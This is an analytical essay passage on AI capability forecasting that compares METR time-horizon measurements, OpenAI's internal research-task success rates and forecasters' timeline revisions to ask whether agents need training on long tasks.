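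In November 2026, METR published results from a set of much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months. The two figures fit METR's older data reasonably well. Going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, and the models were released about ten months apart, which gives 3.4 months per doubling.

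### Tasks from real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human help. The table groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. The odds are the success rate divided by the failure rate.

| Human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 | Odds in March | Odds in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
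| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.54 |

These figures allow a rough check of Ruthenis's prediction that newer agents would manage longer tasks, but that their success would still fall about as steeply on tasks beyond that length. On METR's curve, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 2^β, where β is the slope. In March, doubling the length cut the odds in half, so β was about 1. In October it cut them by only 37%, so β was about 0.66. The curve became flatter, as we would expect if agents were acquiring a more general ability to do long work.

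This is weak evidence, because each slope comes from only two points, and researchers decide what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in the tasks researchers choose may explain part of the improvement. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring a training run can take many hours without being very difficult. If researchers delegated more such work in October, long tasks would look easier even if the agents hadn't changed.

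The kind of work seems to affect success more than doubling a task's length does. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Tasks may be shorter in some of these kinds of work, so length could explain part of the difference.

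If we assume that typical tasks were near the middle of each range, the same curve implies a 50% success rate on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the working week METR found for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

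### Why the two measurements differ so much

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of forecasts based on METR's data, compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Mythos Preview had reached four hours on METR's tasks, but the critique estimates nine minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own figure because it allows for impossible assignments and faulty tools.

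Much of this gap may arise because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who are new to it. The critique cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast, so a job that takes METR's contractors four hours might take an expert 24 minutes. But the models at OpenAI and Google were newer than Mythos Preview, and the critique estimates that they would have managed tasks 33 to 41 times as long on METR's set. Allowing for a factor of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times.

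METR's tasks also differ from those a researcher at OpenAI may give an agent. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The agents it tests do substantially worse when somebody judges their work as a whole. The OpenAI researcher may assign an experiment that depends on last week's conversation, and may reject code that passes every test because nobody else could maintain it.

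This gives some support to the view that agents must keep learning on the job. If people who know a project can finish a task in a tenth of the time a newcomer needs, an agent that starts every task as a newcomer is at a serious disadvantage. But OpenAI's agents may do badly for other reasons, such as poor judgement about experiments, and better notes might give them most of the knowledge they lack. To separate these causes, OpenAI could give its agents and some newly hired engineers the same tasks and documents.

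### Why the speed-up fits both main views

Time horizons began to grow faster around the time companies started using much more reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of training. We would expect time horizons to rise under either of two explanations. A supporter of long practice can say that developers gave agents longer and longer tasks, and that each extension taught them to work a little longer. Kokotajlo would say that a lot of practice on short tasks made agents more reliable and better at checking their work, and that they needed only a few long tasks to apply these habits over several hours.

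AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting a much larger amount of reinforcement learning to bring time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. That didn't happen. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. A sudden jump would have been more informative, and we might have expected one if models already had general skill at long work and needed only a little practice to bring it out. But steady growth isn't a serious problem for this view, because companies introduce training methods gradually and the "little" long practice in Kokotajlo's example is still a hundred million tasks.

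Other things besides reinforcement learning have also changed. METR spent from August to October 2026 at Anthropic, where it saw internal data on training, computation and unreleased models. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the reason. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate was very uncertain.

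AI assistance could have helped Anthropic build longer training tasks, but it could equally have led to better pretraining data, a better harness or more varied short tasks. Any of these might lengthen a model's time horizon, so even with a perfect record of time horizons, we couldn't determine how much training on long tasks had contributed.

The new METR tests did show a limit to how far current training carries over. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People who bet on training with many scored tasks expect more transfer than this.

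These tests concern judgement, though, which depends on more than the length of a task. Someone can score a philosophical argument in a few minutes and still get it wrong. Results on choosing a new research direction are harder to interpret, because a developer can't easily define success and may have to wait months to see it. An agent that chose badly might lack practice on long tasks, or might only lack practice on tasks that are hard to score.

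The limit also shows signs of moving. The researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they identified. Some who worked on pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two months later, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher's idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in other areas still credited people with all the ideas they named.

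### How long were the training runs?

To tell the two views apart, we would need to compare the length of the runs a model trained on with the length of the runs in which it still works well. If it worked well in runs much longer than those it trained on, its skills would be carrying over. If the two lengths increased only together from one model to the next, long practice would look more important.

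Developers of some open-weight models have published some of the data this comparison needs. Kimi K3's reinforcement learning included attempts that were a million tokens long. Alibaba had Qwen 3.8 attempt each task 16 times, and on most tasks the slowest attempt took at least four hours. These figures are in tokens and in the agent's running time, while METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, so we have to convert them before comparing.

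The agent that rebuilt gotree was 6 to 49 times as fast as a person. At those speeds, a four-hour training run corresponds to 24 to 196 hours of human work, or roughly three working days to five working weeks. A task that takes a person a working week would take the agent between 49 minutes and 6.7 hours, so an agent that completes such a task may not be working for longer than it did in a four-hour training run. This conversion relies on a single programming task, and agents may be much slower at other work.

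Some agents have worked for far longer than four hours. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on gotree in one MirrorCode run, and another run lasted 19 days. The gotree result is evidence of transfer only if Opus 4.7 trained on much shorter runs, and we can't infer how Anthropic trained Claude from Alibaba's training runs. Without knowing how good the agent's work was on the last day of the 19-day run, we can conclude only that an agent can keep going that long.

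Kimi K3 comes closer to a usable comparison, because its developers describe both its training and a long project it completed. Kimi trained on million-token attempts, and it finished an astrophysics project in about two hours. Alibaba's agents processed up to about a million tokens in runs of several hours, so Kimi's project could well have been no longer than the attempts it trained on. If so, both views predict that it would succeed.

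The harness makes the comparison harder still, because it can keep shortening the record. A week-long run could then last far longer than any run in training, yet give the model an ordinary amount to read at each step. A useful disclosure would therefore state how long whole runs lasted in training, how long the model's input was, and whether the harness shortened the record in training as it does in use.

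The distribution of training run lengths is also more informative than the maximum. A company might train on one 20-hour run for every million short ones, or use half its computation on 20-hour runs. The maximum would be 20 hours either way, but good performance on week-long work would be much stronger evidence for transfer if nearly all the runs were short.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep such details private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. Access to such evidence might not be enough either, because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret much of what was redacted, which had several plausible explanations.

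### Tests that people named in advance

In 2025 a LessWrong commenter who doubted that very powerful AI was close wrote that "competent agentic behavior" would make them at least 75% confident that such AI could arrive soon. The commenter thought models were good at answering questions but bad at getting things done. Claude had made terrible decisions when running a small vending machine business, and the commenter knew of no language model that had finished a Pokémon game without changes to its harness during the game.

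Another participant suggested a more precise test, in which an agent would have to succeed often at messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week. It would also have to debug and revise its work, and ask the person who set the task when something was ambiguous. The commenter accepted this test and said a time horizon of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough.

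Agents have now exceeded the required length on METR's tasks, but those tasks are not messy. The same is true of gotree, a task that would take an engineer at least two weeks. The original program determines the correct output, so an agent never has to ask what its user meant. On OpenAI's real research tasks of four to eight hours, agents succeeded without help only about a third of the time. TechRadar also reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. This matters because the commenter considered an agent's ability to avoid fooling itself a core part of agency. On this evidence, agents have passed the test for well-specified software work but not for the messy work that the participants had in mind.

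Another test came from the scenario *AI 2027*, in which one curve had the time horizon at 80% success reaching four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 appeared, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed its horizon at that success rate as 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would reach four hours in time. Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was too optimistic by only a few months.

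OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" that could take on some tasks that would occupy a person for a few days. In September 2026, it announced that it had met this goal in an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The following month, its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. The two results are consistent, since an intern can finish some projects of several days and still need help with many shorter ones.

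None of these tests specifies how the agent should have trained, so we learn little from a pass about whether long practice is necessary. The LessWrong discussion of Pokémon addressed that question more directly. One participant thought Claude had done impressively for a model with no training on anything similar, and expected agents to improve once companies added such games to reinforcement learning. The commenter replied that a general agent should be tested on tasks it hasn't trained on. If Claude now ran the vending machine well, we would still need to know whether Anthropic had trained it to run shops.

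## What each answer implies for forecasts

Anyone predicting when agents will do a month's or a year's work alone has to assume something about how well training on short tasks prepares them for long ones. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question, and the choice of assumption can move the predicted date by a few months to more than ten years.

### From training costs to years

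In Cotra's 2020 model, the compute needed for training grows in proportion to effective horizon length. Compared with a typical horizon of half a minute, her median estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative model was about 3,000 times higher for a horizon of nine hours and about ten million times higher for a horizon of a year. How long developers would need to increase their training compute that much depends on how fast their resources grow.

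Forecasters often measure that growth as effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) compares two models by how much more computation a team would have needed to match the later model using the earlier one's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice as much computation as the earlier one, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

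*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. It also cites an estimate that computation alone has historically grown three- to fourfold. If resources grow by a factor *g* each year, a training cost that is *f* times higher delays the result by

delay in years = log f / log g

| Comparison | Factor | Delay at tenfold a year | Delay at threefold a year |
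|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mixture, against short tasks alone | 2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Cotra's nine-hour horizon, against half a minute | 3,000 | 3.5 years | 7.3 years |
| Cotra's weak transfer (20% at each step), against strong (80%) | 150,000 | 5.2 years | 10.8 years |
| A million seconds for every datapoint, against one second | 1 million | 6 years | 12.6 years |
| Cotra's one-year horizon, against half a minute | 10 million | 7 years | 14.7 years |

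If Kokotajlo is right about the mixture, practice on long tasks hardly matters to a forecast, because a factor of two adds a delay of less than eight months at either rate. Such practice would matter more than almost anything else if every datapoint had to be long.

The larger delays are probably too short in one respect, because they assume that growth continues at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons* points out that buying chips at the recent pace would cost trillions of dollars after 2030. A four-month delay ends before spending reaches that limit, but a 12.6-year delay does not. AI Futures Project expects computation and research staff to grow more slowly the further ahead it projects, which spreads the later part of its forecast over many years. More chips also can't make a single long run finish much sooner. The larger delays are probably too long in another respect, because the largest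 factors apply only if a model trains at full length throughout, and developers can start with short tasks and lengthen them.

It is also unclear which column applies to long practice. Better algorithms for predicting text might not reduce the resources needed for a two-week run, in which case the threefold column is closer. But training on pieces of long records, as in the paper-reproduction experiment, is an algorithmic improvement meant to reduce those resources.

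### Extending the time-horizon trend

Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizons instead of a training budget. The trend in those horizons already reflects whatever practice developers gave their agents, so a forecaster can extend it without knowing how long the training runs were. But the forecaster still makes an assumption about practice when guessing whether the trend will last.

Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, which is METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A working month (167 hours) is then 3.4 doublings away, and a working year (about 2,000 hours) is 7. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months (105 days) for recent models. At that pace, agents would reach a working month around March 2027 and a working year around March 2028.

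If agents have to practise on full-length tasks, each doubling of task length also doubles the computation needed for training. If the computation available grows fourfold a year, task length can double only every six months. The waits then become 1.7 and 3.5 years, which gives dates in late 2027 and the autumn of 2029.

Both calculations are illustrations. The first extends a line without any account of what produces it, and the second leaves out better algorithms. Six months after the starting point, the first predicts a time horizon of about 53 hours and the second 32. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra in September was about a working week, or 40 hours, which falls between them. (METR used a different set of tasks for that estimate, so even a closer match to one line would mean little.)

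Cautious extrapolations have been too low so far. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Soon afterwards, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she called her software forecasts already "much too conservative". GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours with more than three months of the year left.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

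AI Futures Project expects the trend to bend upwards, because it thinks each further extension will require fewer new skills than the last. The consequences for a forecast are easiest to see in a simple model where each doubling takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time that the previous one took. If the first doubling takes *d* days, then

time for n doublings = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With *d* at 105 days and *r* at 0.9, agents reach a working month in about 10 months and a working year in a year and a half. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1,050 days, so the time horizon becomes infinite early in 2029. With *r* at 0.95 this happens near the end of 2031, and with *r* at 1 it never happens. Nobody could measure such a small difference in *r* from a few years of noisy data. Forecasters have to choose a value based mostly on the argument about skills, so their choice largely reflects their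 view about transfer.

AI Futures Project's original forecast, published with *AI 2027* in 2025, combined the possibility of such growth with several forecasters' estimates of the time horizon an agent would need to match or exceed the best human programmers. One gave an average of six weeks, with an 80% range from 16 hours to 4,000 hours. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave an upper figure of 1,200 years. He suspected that METR's tasks were so much tidier than real work that an agent might need a very long time horizon on them to handle a few months of real work. The model's median dates for an agent at least as good as the best programmers ranged from October 2027 to January 2032, depending on whose estimates it used.

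The group has since become more critical of its own method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), its forecasters list two "huge weaknesses". The first is that they don't know what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite one would. The second is that disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth leads to vastly different dates.

The acceleration since 2024 doesn't settle the disagreement. METR noted in its original paper that the acceleration might be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents for the first time. If so, the curve would steepen and then return to its old slope, and for a while it would look just like the start of faster-than-exponential growth.

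Another dispute is whether agents are improving as quickly at real work as at METR's tasks. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict, and the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had earlier estimated the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks at AI companies at a factor of two or three and found no sign that it was growing rapidly. *The Most Important Charts* has newer data and a more direct measure, but four months is a short period, and researchers may have given agents harder jobs as the agents improved. Still, faster-than-exponential growth on METR's tasks would matter much less if it didn't appear in the work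 companies need done.

### Measuring how much agents help

AI Futures Project now gives most weight to a different quantity, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The group says AI has reached the level of an Automated Coder when a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder level. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

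The current uplift is hard to measure. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Using these figures in the same calculation moves the answer by months or years in either direction.

This method doesn't require an assumption about how developers trained their agents, but the dispute over long practice affects whether uplift can reach 20. If agents did 90% of programming work instantly and people still had to do the other 10%, the whole job would be at most ten times as fast. For an uplift of 20, people's share has to fall to 5% or less. Suppose the last tenth consists of decisions like choosing a design that will still be sound in two months, and agents can't learn to make these from short tasks. Uplift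 would then follow the predicted curve until it stopped at about 10. The group's full model has a setting for a long tail of work that agents can't yet do, so a forecaster can include this possibility, but again has to guess the size of the tail.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same person chose the inputs to all three and the forecasters concede in the update that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. They also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

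### The case for a slowdown

*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect the opposite. A company can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it takes up a small share of training computation. Going from 1% to 50% is a fiftyfold increase with no growth in the total. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total. The post therefore predicts that time horizons will return to doubling about every seven months sometime in 2026 or 2027.

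This prediction best fits the view that agents need practice on full-length tasks. If each doubling of task length doubles the cost, a fiftyfold increase allows between five and six doublings before the easy gains end. On Kokotajlo's view, some of the same increase would go into varied short tasks whose benefits carry over to longer ones, so the end of the fast expansion should slow progress less.

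A slowdown wouldn't undo the earlier gains. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave time horizons about ten times longer than two years at the old pace of seven months would have. If growth returned to the old pace from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, time horizons would reach a working month in late 2027 and a working year around the end of 2029. These dates are close to the ones in the illustration where training cost doubles with task length.

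When the post appeared, one reader noticed that time horizons at 80% success had risen quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to their earlier slope, as the prediction implies. METR's later results show no such slowdown in 2026, though the post's predicted range also includes 2027.

### What the trend leaves out if agents must learn at work

METR chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees take about that long to get used to a job. It reasoned that an agent with a one-month time horizon could learn how a company works, as a new employee does. Someone who thinks agents must keep learning after release would reject that inference, because METR's tasks are self-contained. An agent could complete a task that takes a person a month (167 working hours) without learning anything about a particular employer.

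On this view, extending METR's trend tells us when agents will be able to do a month of well-described work, but not when they can replace an employee. The second date depends on whether stored notes and long inputs are good enough. If they aren't, it depends on an advance in continual learning, and nobody can read the date of an invention off a trend. (Patel's guess was five to ten years.)

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. METR's trend points to the early end of that range. Alexander thinks the trend is probably informative, but his forecast includes a long tail of late dates for several reasons, including the possibility that agents need a kind of memory or continual learning that improvised notes can't replace.

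### How Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil have moved

In Habryka's 2023 dialogue, three forecasters gave their median estimates of the time until AI could automate 99% of the jobs that people can do remotely. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063. The forecasters who expected more from short training and a little tinkering gave shorter timelines, although they also disagreed about other things.

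Erdil's forecast has changed the least in proportion. AI companies' revenue had grown faster than expected but agency had improved only on trend, so Erdil later put complete automation of remote jobs 30 years away instead of 40. Erdil and Kokotajlo also found a possible bet. Kokotajlo, who doesn't program but has many ideas for machine learning experiments, thought that within 4 years AI assistants would probably be able to replace the engineers needed to build and run most of them. Erdil thought they probably wouldn't be able to within 15. The success rates OpenAI reported for its research tasks in October 2026 suggest that Kokotajlo had the better side of the bet.

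Cotra's views changed a good deal within about a year. She had helped fund a set of agent benchmarks, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected agents to be halfway to the top scores by the end of 2024. They improved almost twice as fast as she expected. Her views would have changed even more, but agents were still no use to her personally, and she had expected that by then one would be able to book flights and shop for simple things.

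Kokotajlo's forecast moved later and then earlier again. The timeline in *AI 2027* was close to his median when the group began writing it, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the time the scenario appeared, his median had moved to 2028. The later revisions concern two milestones, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. The second is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. The April dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

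| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| After METR's November report | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The November revision appeared in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argued that people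 who needed METR's assessment to change their minds should have done so months earlier.

We can learn very little from these revisions about whether agents need long practice. The forecasters changed their estimates because agents improved faster than they had expected, or because AI seemed to be speeding up research more than expected. As with METR's trend, either kind of training could have produced those results.

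### The shortcut through AI research

The question might also matter less than the table of delays suggests. Developers could automate AI research before they have agents that are good at long work in general, and the automated researchers could then find out how to build such agents. Cotra's change of mind about training relied on the first of these claims. Many parts of AI research give quick, clear results, such as whether a change makes training faster or lowers a model's prediction error. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's set. It also raises its probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

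The best evidence on the first half is METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI assistance alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) describes part of METR's evidence. METR looked at test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three internal ones better than any public model, and found that scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. A burst of hiring, new data or one research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of them could explain why it continued.

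Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos followed by ordinary progress, so the internal models matter a great deal here. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered several explanations for that jump, including that Mythos was about five times larger than its predecessor and that agents were learning general skills, which would make growth faster than exponential. Todd doubted another explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. METR gives this same cause, but its estimate of the speedup is lower.

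This acceleration happened while agents were still fairly weak at long work. *METR Time Horizons* had guessed that companies would need agents with time horizons of about six months to double the speed of their research. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, when the best published time horizon was about a week. Anthropic's internal models may have had longer time horizons, but probably not 25 times longer. So agents can speed up AI research a lot without being able to manage a project that takes months.

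However, doubling the speed of the people who choose the experiments is easier than replacing them. At OpenAI, people still supply nearly all the central ideas. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas will work, but only on tasks with checkable answers. If the remaining judgement can be learned only by seeing long projects through, fully automating research will require that practice too.

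Outsiders also can't check much of this, because Anthropic's redactions extend to METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report. According to Mother Jones, she thinks the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

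If faster research continues, it shrinks the differences between the forecasts each answer implies. Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year and now grows a hundredfold because progress is twice as fast. A millionfold increase then takes three years instead of six, or about 1.6 years if the speed keeps doubling every year. A twofold increase takes less than two months in either case. Someone who was wrong about whether agents need long practice would be off by about 1.6 to three years, instead of six or more.

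Continued doubling of the speed is much less certain than the acceleration so far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the first step, since a moderate improvement in models produced a great deal of extra labour. They are weaker evidence for the second. Both human and AI researchers need computation for their experiments, and a shortage that hasn't held back a twofold speed-up could still hold back a tenfold one. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers would need more chips to find them. Davidson therefore shifted strongly toward expecting earlier automation of AI research, and more modestly toward expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

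Research on long practice may be among the hardest kinds to speed up this way. To compare two methods of training agents for month-long projects, an automated researcher has to wait for many long runs of each to finish. Testing both methods on short tasks would be faster, but it works only if the method that does better on short tasks also does better on long ones, which is what the researcher would be trying to find out.
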